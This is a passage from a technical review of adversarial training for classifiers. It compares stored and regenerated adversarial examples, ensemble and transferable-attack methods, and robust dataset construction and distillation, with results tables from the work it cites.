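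Adversarial training complicates the method because a perturbation can switch a unit on or off. Bai and colleagues prevent this by requiring each unit to keep its pattern under every allowed perturbation of every training input. A unit with weight vector v must satisfy

|v · x| ≥ ε(|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|)

at each training input x, with the sign of v · x that its pattern prescribes. The right-hand side is the most that a change of ε per coordinate can alter v · x.

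The output is then linear in the perturbation, so the worst case has a formula like the one for logistic regression. With the hinge loss or binary cross-entropy, training becomes a single convex minimisation that requires no attack. On 34 random points in the plane, the method produced a decision boundary that fitted the square of allowed perturbations around each point, whereas standard training fitted only the points.

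The constraints make the result only an upper bound on the lowest robust loss, whereas the clean version is exact. They prevent any unit from having its kink inside the box of allowed perturbations around any training input, but a more robust network might require one there. Each additional training input adds another box where no unit can have its kink.

The constrained problem is convex in the weights, so the minimax theorem applies to it once the adversary can mix perturbations. Some fixed mixture of perturbed training sets then gives the same lowest loss as attacks regenerated as the weights change, but only among networks that satisfy the constraints. Gradient descent on that mixture does not enforce the constraints, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for ordinary training.

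### A fixed dataset that alternating training misses

Even where a suitable fixed dataset exists, a sequence of attacks may not lead to it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) show this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a linear classifier with hinge loss and weight decay. Feature i has mean μᵢ for label +1 and −μᵢ for label −1, and the features are independent given the label. The adversary can change every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its average connection with the label.

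The game has a saddle point with a single perturbation per input. The adversary shifts the robust features by the full ε towards the other class. It shifts the non-robust features by μᵢ, so that they average zero for both labels. The best model on these data gives the non-robust features no weight. Against such a model, no other change to those features would raise the loss, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

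Weight decay also makes the best model under ordinary training unique, so ordinary training on this single perturbed dataset recovers the robust model. The dataset claim holds here even though the loss has a kink and is not concave in the perturbation.

But a standard attack does not produce this dataset. Balcan and colleagues analyse a procedure that computes the worst perturbation for the current model, trains a new model to the optimum on the perturbed data, and repeats. Suppose a feature has μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attack shifts its average for label +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. The feature is still as informative as before but has the opposite sign, so the next model gives it a negative weight. The next attack shifts the average the other way, and the weight changes sign again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough non-robust features and enough weight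 decay, the models keep relying on these features and the weights never converge.

They tested this on synthetic data with one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features like the one above. Alternating training produced a model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They also minimised the robust loss directly, using the formula for the worst perturbation, so that the perturbation changed along with the weights. That model relied mainly on the robust feature and reached 70% clean and robust accuracy.

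A second experiment used handwritten 0s and 1s with ε = 64/255, and the model took five gradient steps per round instead of training to the optimum. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the direct method. The gap depended on how long the model trained on each set of attacks. With one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well. Compared with one step, the robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10 points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three.

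Balcan and colleagues call the result for one step surprising, but by Danskin's theorem, alternating training and the usual form of adversarial training take the same first step after an attack. From the second step on, alternating training uses a perturbation computed for earlier weights, which is why it fails to converge. The usual form takes only one step per attack, so the non-convergence proof does not apply to it. The earlier convergence bound covers it instead, because this loss is convex in the weights.

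### Guarantees that do without duality

Adversarial training can also succeed without a saddle point, and some convergence proofs do not use one. Pauwels's result for exact maximisers is an example, but it guarantees only a stationarity condition, not a robust classifier. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) bounds the robust error for a restricted class of problems.

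Their networks have one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which compute max(αt, t) and so multiply negative numbers by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. Training changes only the hidden layer. The data must be linearly separable with margin γ, meaning that some unit vector v satisfies y(v · x) ≥ γ for every input x with label y. The adversary can move each input a Euclidean distance of at most ν, which must be less than γ.

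A perturbation of length ν lowers y(v · x) by at most ν, so every perturbed input still has a margin of at least γ − ν. Each update on an input with a high loss therefore turns the hidden weights further towards v. This alignment grows in proportion to the number of such updates, while the length of the weights grows only with the square root of that number. Since the alignment cannot outgrow the length, updates with a high loss must eventually become rare.

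That argument works for any allowed perturbations, including useless ones. The second part shows that PGD finds a perturbation that is damaging to the current network whenever a sufficiently damaging one exists. To prove this, Mianjy and Arora replace cross-entropy in the loss that the attack maximises, which is log(1 + e^(−z)) for a margin z, with −log(1 + e^z). The new loss is a lower bound on classification error, which addresses the earlier problem that a high cross-entropy need not mean an error. In their experiments, the change made little difference to the trained networks.

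Together, the two parts imply that a low loss on the attacked inputs leaves few inputs open to a damaging attack. The guarantee ignores errors below a small confidence threshold, which one can lower by starting with smaller output weights. It holds for any width. To bring the error down to order e, training needs a number of updates proportional to at most

1/((γ − ν)²α²e²),

if we leave out factors for the size of the inputs and the initial weights. Halving the difference between the margin and the attack size makes this bound four times as large. Setting α to zero, which turns the leaky ReLU into an ordinary one, makes it infinite, so the theorem does not cover standard ReLU networks.

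Linearly separable data are also an easy case, since a linear classifier would be enough. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge this, but knew of no earlier guarantee for neural networks even in this setting. They cite two analyses of very wide networks with special initial weights. One requires smooth activations and a width exponential in the input dimension, while the other allows ReLU and needs only polynomial width. Both assume the attack is good enough instead of proving that PGD finds such an attack.

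The first part of the proof would still apply to stored perturbations, so the network would learn to classify the stored inputs correctly. But the second part would not apply, because an attack on an earlier network need not reveal the weaknesses of the current one.

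## Experiments with fixed and regenerated adversarial examples

Even where a good fixed dataset exists, training on it requires a way to construct it. The obvious method is to attack an ordinary model once and store the adversarial examples. Rivas and Frank compared this method with regenerating the attacks, using census data. Under a PGD attack of strength 0.2, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 40.38% after training on stored attacks and 72.54% after training on regenerated ones.

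### Stored attacks on income data

The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using records of 45,222 people. The attack may change six numerical features, such as age, weekly working hours and capital gains, and its strength ε is measured in standard deviations. Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression model and a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. For static training, they used the dataset described at the start, which contains the clean data and ten PGD copies made against an ordinary model.

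Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows it in per cent, with each test attack computed against the final model:

| Model and training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.45 | 73.08 | 68.82 | 64.12 |
| Logistic regression, stored attacks | 69.56 | 54.98 | 40.38 | 29.58 |
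| Logistic regression, regenerated attacks | 74.02 | 73.28 | 72.54 | 71.88 |
| ReLU network, ordinary | 78.27 | 73.77 | 68.58 | 62.75 |
| ReLU network, stored attacks | 78.61 | 34.12 | 13.17 | 4.45 |
| ReLU network, regenerated attacks | 77.53 | 76.61 | 75.55 | 74.20 |

Training on stored attacks was worse than no defence. At ε = 0.3, the attack reversed 93.61% of the ReLU network's correct predictions. The network ranked people almost exactly backwards, so the decision threshold did not cause this failure. It gave a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen other person only 2.4% of the time, compared with 87% after training on regenerated attacks.

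The regenerated attacks did not have to be strong. They took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, moving each feature by at most 0.1, but the models trained on them also resisted test attacks three times as large.

The experiment covers only one tabular dataset and two small models. Rivas and Frank kept only averages for the static runs and do not state how strong the stored attacks were. But at ε = 0.2, the differences between stored and regenerated attacks are 32 and 62 points, far larger than the variation between runs of the other methods, which was less than half a point.

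The ReLU network did slightly better on clean data when trained with stored attacks than with ordinary training. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports a similar effect on Higgs boson data, where adding attacks on a base model to the training set improved performance on clean data by about one percentage point, consistently over ten runs. Stored attacks can therefore improve accuracy on clean data, as data augmentation usually aims to do, without making the model robust.

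### Why the linear model matters

Training on stored attacks failed even for logistic regression, which has no kinks and whose loss is convex in the weights. Neither kinks nor non-convexity is therefore needed to explain the failure. The failure also does not refute the dataset claim, because a better fixed dataset may exist.

A weak feature shows how such data can make a linear model worse than ordinary training does. Suppose the feature averages 0.05 for label +1 and −0.05 for label −1, and the attack may move it by 0.1. An ordinary model gives it a positive weight, so the attack lowers it for label +1, to an average of −0.05. In a training set with one clean copy and ten attacked copies, the average for label +1 is

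(0.05 − 10 × 0.05)/11 ≈ −0.04.

In the stored adversarial examples, the feature points the other way, so a new model trained on them gives it a negative weight. A fresh attack on this model raises the feature's average for label +1 to 0.15. If the weight has size w, the feature then contributes −0.15w to the average margin. Training on the stored examples therefore triples the harm from this feature, which contributes only −0.05w under attack in an ordinary model with a weight of the same size.

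Balcan and colleagues found the same sign change in alternating training, but here training stops after the first change. Regenerated attacks would reverse direction when the weight changed sign, and would push it back towards zero.

The ReLU network may have collapsed further because it could predict the label from the perturbation. Most people in the census data have no capital gains, so they share one value of that feature. If the attack on the ordinary model shifts this value slightly down for high earners and slightly up for everyone else, the direction of the shift reveals the label in the attacked copies. A flexible network can learn this rule and still use the other features on clean data, where there is no shift. An attacker who knows the network can then fool it by shifting the value the other way.

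Logistic regression is less able to exploit the shift because it has a single weight for capital gains, and large real gains indicate a high income. Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation, but it would account for the good clean accuracy and the near-total failure under attack. The explanation requires only a flexible model, so a smooth network without kinks could fail in the same way.

### Attacks made for other networks

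Older image experiments had already shown how much a perturbation depends on the network it targets. Mądry and colleagues tested their wide, PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network on attacks computed against several networks of the same architecture. All the attacks used seven PGD steps and ε = 8/255:

| Network attacked | Accuracy of the PGD-trained network |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| Ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |
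| FGSM-trained network | 86.3% |
| Another PGD-trained network | 64.2% |
| The tested network itself | 50.0% |

Attacks designed against an ordinary network lowered the robust network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, while attacks designed against the robust network itself lowered it by 37.3. (The 45.8% accuracy given earlier is for a 20-step attack.) Attacks also transferred poorly in the other direction, since an ordinary network classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the attack targeted a PGD-trained one.

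At a saddle point, the fixed perturbations must be a worst case for the robust model. Perturbations from an ordinary network are far from a worst case for that model, so they are poor candidates for the fixed dataset in minimax theory. Mądry and colleagues used the transferred attacks only for testing, so the test does not show directly what a network would learn from them.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) did train on attacks from other networks. They did so because, in the one-step training described earlier, a network learns to make its own gradient misleading, and it cannot weaken attacks from other networks this way. For each batch, they chose the source of the attacks at random from the current network and several frozen, pre-trained ones. Half of the images in each batch were attacked. The frozen networks' gradients can be computed in advance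 for the whole training set, so this part of the training data is static.

The attack was a one-step method that pushes an image towards the class the network considers least likely. The table gives error rates for the Inception v3 network on ImageNet with ε = 16/256. The last column shows the highest error under any attack transferred from networks that took no part in the training:

| Training | Share of attacks on the current network | Clean error | One-step white-box error | Worst transferred error |
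|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial | All | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two frozen networks | 1/3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three frozen networks | 1/4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Training on attacks from frozen networks helped against attacks from other networks but did not give white-box robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that its error rates under stronger white-box attacks were similar to those of the network trained only on its own one-step attacks. That network misclassified 58.3% of images under a two-step attack and 64.8% under a one-step attack with a random start. Mądry and colleagues likewise concluded that training on attacks from similar networks is not an effective white-box defence, because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for the trained network.

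White-box error rises as the share of current attacks falls, but some of the increase may come from the one-step attack working properly again rather than from the network becoming weaker. In the network trained only on its own attacks, the one-step attack reached just 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 13% and 18% in the two ensemble-trained networks.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that if a network has a low loss on stored attacks from several sources, its loss on a new attack distribution is also low, apart from a sampling error and a term for how differently the stored and new attacks can affect the networks under consideration. This bound is useful when an attacker works from an unrelated network and produces perturbations similar to the stored ones. A white-box attacker chooses the perturbations after seeing the trained network, so they need not be similar.

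One of their ensemble-trained networks came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, where attackers had no access to the models. It classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly. This is an advantage if the model stays secret, but it is a weaker property than low robust loss, which requires the loss to be low under every allowed perturbation.

### Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs

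Perturbations can remain effective after the network is updated. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) saved a network after each of the last three epochs (passes through the training data) before a chosen point in adversarial training. Attacks made on the saved versions kept more than 93% of their strength against the later network, measured by either errors or loss. Attacks made on networks trained separately from different random starting weights transferred less well.

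Their method, ATTA, exploits this by storing one perturbation for every training image and, in the next epoch, starting the attack from there instead of from the clean image. The search for a maximiser can then continue over many epochs. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch for ten epochs produced as high a loss as a new 12-step attack. On handwritten digits, one step per epoch for 40 epochs matched a new 35-step attack.

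The table compares the resulting CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy is under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new step | 93.18% | 22.30% | 435 minutes |
| 10 new steps | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 minutes |
| Stored start, 1 step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 minutes |
| Stored start, 10 steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 minutes |

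Starting from stored perturbations saved time and does not seem to have reduced robustness. The improvement over training with ten new attack steps is less certain. Both one-step methods compute one attack step per image in each epoch, but one took more than three times as long as the other, so they probably ran for different numbers of epochs. Zheng and colleagues trained with ATTA for 40 epochs and used the recommended settings for the older method. Longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy, so the schedule may account for some of the difference.

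The handwritten-digit results are a better guide to the effect of reuse, because the ordinary 40-step method worked well there. The 40-step method reached 96.21% robust accuracy in 3,933 seconds, while ATTA reached 96.31% in 297 seconds with one step per epoch. Training with one step per epoch but no stored starting points reached only 15.82%.

Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations from the start of training, when the weights change quickly, tend to be useless later. On CIFAR-10 they therefore discarded all stored perturbations every ten epochs and started again from small random ones, but they never reset them on handwritten digits. How long a perturbation stays useful thus depends on the data and on how fast the network is changing, not on a fixed number of updates.

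ATTA always takes at least one attack step against the current network before it trains on an image, so the stored perturbation is a starting point that the new step can correct. This avoids most of the work of finding a maximiser, but it does not test whether one could train on the stored perturbations unchanged. These results therefore need not conflict with Balcan and colleagues' experiment on handwritten 0s and 1s, where taking three weight updates per attack instead of one lowered robust accuracy by almost 20 points.

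Later one-step methods kept this correction. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts FGSM from perturbations saved in the previous batch or epoch, or from a running combination of gradients over all earlier epochs. The saved perturbations require extra memory but no extra gradient computations, as *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) points out. The perturbations from the previous batch were computed for different images, so any benefit must come from patterns that many images share.

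### New examples and current examples

Regenerated attacks give the network more distinct inputs than stored ones do, and they target the current network. Comparing stored and regenerated attacks therefore changes both factors at once.

A random crop or rotation does not depend on the network, so ordinary augmentation isolates the benefit of new images. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, studied 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10. In the dynamic version, they transformed each image afresh every time it came up in training. In the static version, they transformed the training set only once, so the number of distinct images stayed the same as without augmentation.

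Almost every static augmentation gave lower test accuracy than the 89.7% from clean data. A few versions of cropping did slightly better, but by less than the standard error. For transformations with a random element, the static version always did worse than the dynamic one.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute the benefit of augmentation to the larger number of distinct training images. In a further experiment that supports this, they flipped every image left to right, which adds no variety because the network sees only the mirrored version. They then switched the flip off partway through training, so the network saw the original images for the first time. When they chose the switching time well, the final accuracy was higher than when they flipped half of the images at random throughout.

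A larger stored set can solve this problem, and four copies of each image were enough for PRIME. But Rivas and Frank stored ten attacked copies of each record and still got worse results than with ordinary training.

For logistic regression, we can rule out a lack of novelty as the cause. If the model under attack is frozen, an exact attack returns the same perturbation every time, because the perturbation depends only on the label and the signs of the weights. Rerunning the attack before each update would reproduce the stored data, so regeneration matters in this case only because the attack uses the current weights.

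For a ReLU network, attacking a frozen model from new random starts can find different perturbations. A useful control would rerun such attacks at every update, so that the examples are new each time but are computed against the frozen model rather than the current one. Rivas and Frank did not include this control. Tramèr and colleagues' results suggest that variety alone would help little, since adding a third frozen network lowered the worst transferred error only from 34.0% to 33.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues' noise experiment also suggests this.

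Another way to separate the two effects is to change only how the added examples are selected. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes three methods that use a generative model to produce natural variations of each training image. Two select variations that give the current network a high loss, while the third adds a fixed number of randomly selected variations. The random method relies on diversity alone, so it is much closer to ordinary augmentation.

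Generating adversarial examples against the current network can backfire when the attack is weak, as in catastrophic overfitting. Fixed examples avoid this problem, but they are not updated when the network develops a different weakness.

### Ordinary augmentation during adversarial training

Adversarial training does not replace ordinary augmentation. Mądry and colleagues combined PGD with random crops and flips on CIFAR-10. Regenerating an attack produces a new perturbation of the same photograph, so the network can still overfit to the photographs. This may contribute to robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy that Robey and colleagues observed in PGD training.

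Zheng and colleagues' tests of ATTA show how much the ordinary transformations can matter. Their transformations were flips and crops that shift the image by a few pixels. If the training code stores a perturbation and then crops the image differently in the next epoch, the two no longer line up. ATTA avoids this by undoing the crop and flip before it stores the perturbation, and then applying the new ones to the image and perturbation together. With one attack step per epoch, the results were:

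| Treatment of images and stored perturbations | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No crops or flips | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Crops and flips, perturbations out of line | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Crops and flips, perturbations realigned | 85.71% | 50.96% |

Misalignment lowered robust accuracy by 8.4 points, even though the stored perturbations came from the previous epoch and the attack took a new step each time. The higher clean accuracy in the second row suggests that misaligned perturbations were too weak to affect training much. A perturbation can therefore become a poor starting point because the image has moved, even if the network has hardly changed.

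Removing the crops and flips also solves the alignment problem, but robust accuracy was 9.3 points lower than with the full method. Without them the network trains on fewer distinct images, which would make overfitting more likely. Zheng and colleagues do not report how robust accuracy changed during these runs, so the lower result could have another cause. They found the same order with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Robust accuracy was 41.65% without crops and flips, 48.38% with misaligned perturbations and 54.50% with realigned ones.

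*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) applied flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to already attacked images. The network had been trained with the same kinds of transformations. About 95% of ordinary PGD examples still produced the attacker's chosen label. The perturbation moves with the picture and so stays aligned with it, unlike in Zheng and colleagues' middle row.

By contrast, when the same transformations were applied to attacks that hardly transferred to other networks, the attacked network classified about 86% of those examples correctly. Ordinary augmentation may therefore disrupt perturbations that depend on peculiarities of one network while leaving most standard attacks intact. This is another reason not to replace attacks on the current model with random transformations, even though the transformations take less computation.

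### Comparisons on text

The same question arises for language models, where an attack changes words instead of pixel values. Ivgi and Berant compared static augmentation with running the attack at every training step, and found that regenerating the attacks made the models more robust. Even attacks that sampled random word changes during training worked better than stored attacks from a search that required more computation.

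*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) regenerates attacks less often. A universal trigger is a short piece of text that causes errors when added to many different inputs. Each round finds new triggers for the current model, adds them to the training data and fine-tunes the model for up to five epochs. Over 100 rounds, accuracy under attack trended upward but varied considerably between rounds. Fine-tuning on the attacked examples alone worked better than also including the original data.

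The continued improvement suggests that the first set of triggers was not enough. But later models had also trained for longer and on more triggers, so a fair test would fine-tune a second model for just as long on a large set of triggers made in the first round.

Many language models use GELU or another smooth function instead of ReLU, which removes the kinks from those units. Stored attacks still become outdated, because the model's weaknesses change as its weights change.

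## Fixed datasets built from an already robust model

In Rivas and Frank's experiments, training on stored attacks left models less robust than ordinary training did. Some other fixed datasets make models more robust. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images so that a network trained on them without attacks resisted some small perturbations.

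### Matching the features of a robust network

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust features, which an attack can cancel or reverse. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tried to build a training set in which only robust features predict the label.

They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The last layer of such a network takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before it, so these numbers, g(x), are the features that the network uses to classify an image x. For each training image x with label y, they then took three steps:

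1. They picked another training image at random, regardless of its label.
2. They changed its pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to bring its features as close as possible to g(x).
3. They stored the resulting image with the label y.

Starting from a random image is meant to make non-robust features useless for predicting y. Patterns that the robust network does not use should stay roughly as they were in the starting image, which is unrelated to y. This is an assumption, because nothing in the procedure forces those patterns to stay the same.

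Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on the stored images and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The table compares it with other networks, with ε as the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
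| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

These are small perturbations. Spread evenly over the image, a length of 0.25 changes each colour value by only about 1.2 of 255 levels.

The control in the last row used the same procedure with features from an ordinary network and gave no robustness, so rewriting the images was not enough by itself. The results also held for new networks with a different architecture, which suggests that the images do not simply encode the original network's weights.

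Robust accuracy was still far below that of adversarial training, partly because the rewritten images differ from natural ones. At ε = 0.25, a network trained on rewritten images had robust accuracy of 77.33% on those images, 62.49% on new images rewritten in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

To check the result, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps. They also tried an attack that maximises a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, instead of the cross-entropy. In both cases accuracy levelled off at about 48%.

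### Optimising the data directly

One can also look for a robust dataset without starting from a robust network. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, treated the training data as the thing to optimise, and searched for data that would give the trained model a low robust loss. For a neural network, every change to the data would require training again. They avoided this by using kernel regression, which has a formula for the trained model:

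f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

Here X and Y are the stored inputs and labels, and K measures how similar two inputs are. With the neural tangent kernel as K, the formula describes an infinitely wide network trained with a very small learning rate.

The adv-KIP algorithm repeatedly draws real training images and attacks them with PGD against the current kernel model. It then changes the stored images and labels to lower the loss on the attacked images. The finished dataset is fixed, but building it requires generating new attacks as the model changes.

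Tsilivis and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on the result. They also rebuilt the feature-matching dataset, this time from a network trained against a limit on each pixel. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 per pixel:

| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, adv-KIP data | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
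| Small convolutional network, feature-matched data | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| Small convolutional network, adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| VGG11, adv-KIP data | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| VGG11, feature-matched data | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| VGG11, adversarial training | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |

Under PGD, both fixed datasets seem to beat adversarial training by a wide margin. Under AutoAttack, almost nothing is left.

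The cause was overconfidence, which left PGD with almost no gradient to follow, much as it had weakened the attacks on Raina and colleagues' text classifiers. The small network trained on adv-KIP data kept 66.33% accuracy against the part of AutoAttack that follows the cross-entropy gradient, but only 0.03% against a part that uses no gradients. Its accuracy under PGD also began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had already reached zero.

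Tsilivis and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues published. Under AutoAttack, the networks' accuracy was between 0.2% and 6.9% against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, and between 7.2% and 26.3% against perturbations of length 0.25. The networks were therefore somewhat robust to the smaller perturbations, but their accuracy was much lower than the original 48%.

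The original network might not have done as badly. The retest did not include a ResNet-50, and its networks seem to have had more gradient masking. At a perturbation length of 0.5, the small network kept 63.73% accuracy under PGD, compared with 21.85% for the original. The original had also withstood an attack on score differences, which overconfidence does not flatten in the same way. The retest does show that the dataset does not reliably make networks robust, since the outcome depends heavily on which network one trains and how.

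The best result under AutoAttack comes from *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022). The method starts with a copy of the original training images and edits it in rounds, keeping the labels unchanged. Each round updates a network on the copy, attacks the original images with PGD against that network, and edits the copy to lower the loss on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the finished dataset reached 59.52% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.25.

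Wu and colleagues compare this 59.52% with 48.20% for the best earlier method. The 48.20% matches the figure in the first table above, which did not come from AutoAttack, so the two numbers may not be comparable. But 59.52% under a strong attack is far above what ordinary training gives, which is good evidence that a fixed dataset can produce partial robustness, at least to small perturbations.

### Robust dataset distillation

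Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and a distilled version typically has between 1 and 50. *DD-RobustBench* (2024) reports that models trained on distilled data are generally more robust than models trained on the full data, and that smaller distilled sets often do better than larger ones. But Tsilivis and colleagues found almost no robustness in models trained on datasets distilled with kernels for clean accuracy alone.

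Several newer methods explicitly aim for robustness. Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, penalise the curvature of the loss during distillation, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. They report better accuracy and robustness than with adversarial training. But Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, point out that those tests used relatively weak attacks.

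Lai and colleagues instead make ordinary training on the synthetic images imitate adversarial training on the full dataset. They first run adversarial training and save a moving average of the weights after each epoch. They then start a network from one of these saved points, train it for a few ordinary steps on the synthetic images, and measure how far it ends up from a later saved point:

‖θ_trained − θ_later‖² / ‖θ_later − θ_start‖².

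Gradient descent changes the synthetic images to reduce this distance. Adversarial training helped only when combined with the moving average. With ten images per class, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 4/255 was 5.55% when the saved weights came from ordinary training, 4.80% when they came from adversarial training without averaging, and 11.85% with averaging. Lai and colleagues think that, without averaging, the weights change too abruptly for training on the synthetic images to reproduce.

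With one image per class, their method scored 14.33% under PGD, against 6.48% for ordinary distillation. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the gain was about half as large, with scores of 12.21% and 8.21%. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack.

Two later methods also compare clean and attacked images while building the dataset. ROME (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *ROME is Forged in Adversity*) uses a robust model as a guide and brings the features of attacked images closer to those of clean ones. C²R (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*) prioritizes the images closest to being misclassified and also pushes the features of different classes apart.

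Li and colleagues report that C²R's robust accuracy is 2.8 points higher on average than that of earlier methods. Their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are less encouraging. The table includes D⁴M, which generates typical images of each class and has no step designed for robustness:

| Images per class | Method | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D⁴M | 23.4% | 14.8% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
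| 1 | ROME | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 | C²R | 35.0% | 24.1% | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| 50 | D⁴M | 69.8% | 43.0% | 21.8% | 3.5% |
| 50 | ROME | 60.2% | 38.7% | 19.0% | 3.1% |
| 50 | C²R | 64.7% | 40.7% | 22.5% | 3.6% |

With one image per class, the robust methods clearly help, although the models classify poorly even without an attack. With 50 images per class, C²R is no more than a point better than D⁴M at any ε in the table, and D⁴M is more accurate on clean images.

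At the usual ε of 8/255, C²R's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was at most 4.2% for any number of images. The small adversarially trained network in Tsilivis and colleagues' tests had 26.2% accuracy at the same ε under the stronger AutoAttack. As of 2026, robust distillation is therefore not a substitute for adversarial training.

### How these datasets differ from least favourable data

Least favourable data consist of allowed perturbations chosen to keep even the best model's loss high. The methods above instead look for data on which ordinary training produces a model with low robust loss, and the stored images need not be allowed perturbations of the originals.

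In feature matching, the search starts from an unrelated photograph and may end at any image with valid pixel values. Tsilivis and colleagues change the labels as well as the images, and a distilled image need not correspond to any particular original.

This extra freedom can produce a robust model even where the duality gap is not zero. Take the earlier ReLU unit with weight decay, whose loss is

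1 − ReLU(θδ) + 0.1θ²,

where the adversary can present δ = 1 or δ = −1. The most robust model is θ = 0, but no mixture of the two inputs leads ordinary training to it. If we instead store the input δ = 0, which the adversary can't present, the loss becomes 1 + 0.1θ² and ordinary training finds θ = 0. The duality gap is still 0.4. The success of a fixed dataset is therefore not evidence that the minimax argument applies to the network.

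A linear model studied by Wu and colleagues shows why these datasets can work when stored attacks fail. The data has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (1 or −1), and many weak ones. Each weak feature has variance 1 and a mean of μ for label 1 and −μ for label −1. Ordinary training on this data gives over 99% clean accuracy, but less than 0.2% robust accuracy if the adversary can move each feature by 2μ. Wu and colleagues prove that training on the dataset their method aims for gives a robust classifier.

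Suppose μ = 0.01 and the adversary can move each feature by 0.02. We could change the weak features in several ways before training:

| Stored data | Average of a weak feature for label +1 | Weight after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | Positive |
| Attack on an ordinary model | −0.01 | Negative |
| Least favourable shift | 0 | Zero |
| Weak features erased | 0 | Zero |

As before, training on the stored attack reverses the weight, while Balcan and colleagues' least favourable shift brings it to zero with an allowed perturbation. Erasing the features also brings the weight to zero, but a typical weak feature is about 1 in size, so erasing it takes a change about 50 times larger than the adversary could make. Feature matching is closer to erasure because it is meant to make the patterns that a robust network does not use unrelated to the label.

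Most of these methods need adversarial training, or something very like it, to identify which patterns to remove. Feature matching, ROME and Lai and colleagues' method all rely on a robust model, while adv-KIP, C²R and Wu and colleagues' method run attacks against a changing model as they build the data. The curvature penalty avoids this, but the evidence for it is weaker. A fixed dataset saves computation mainly when people reuse it. Wu and colleagues suggest that someone with enough computing power could build a robust dataset once, and others could then train their own networks on it with standard training.
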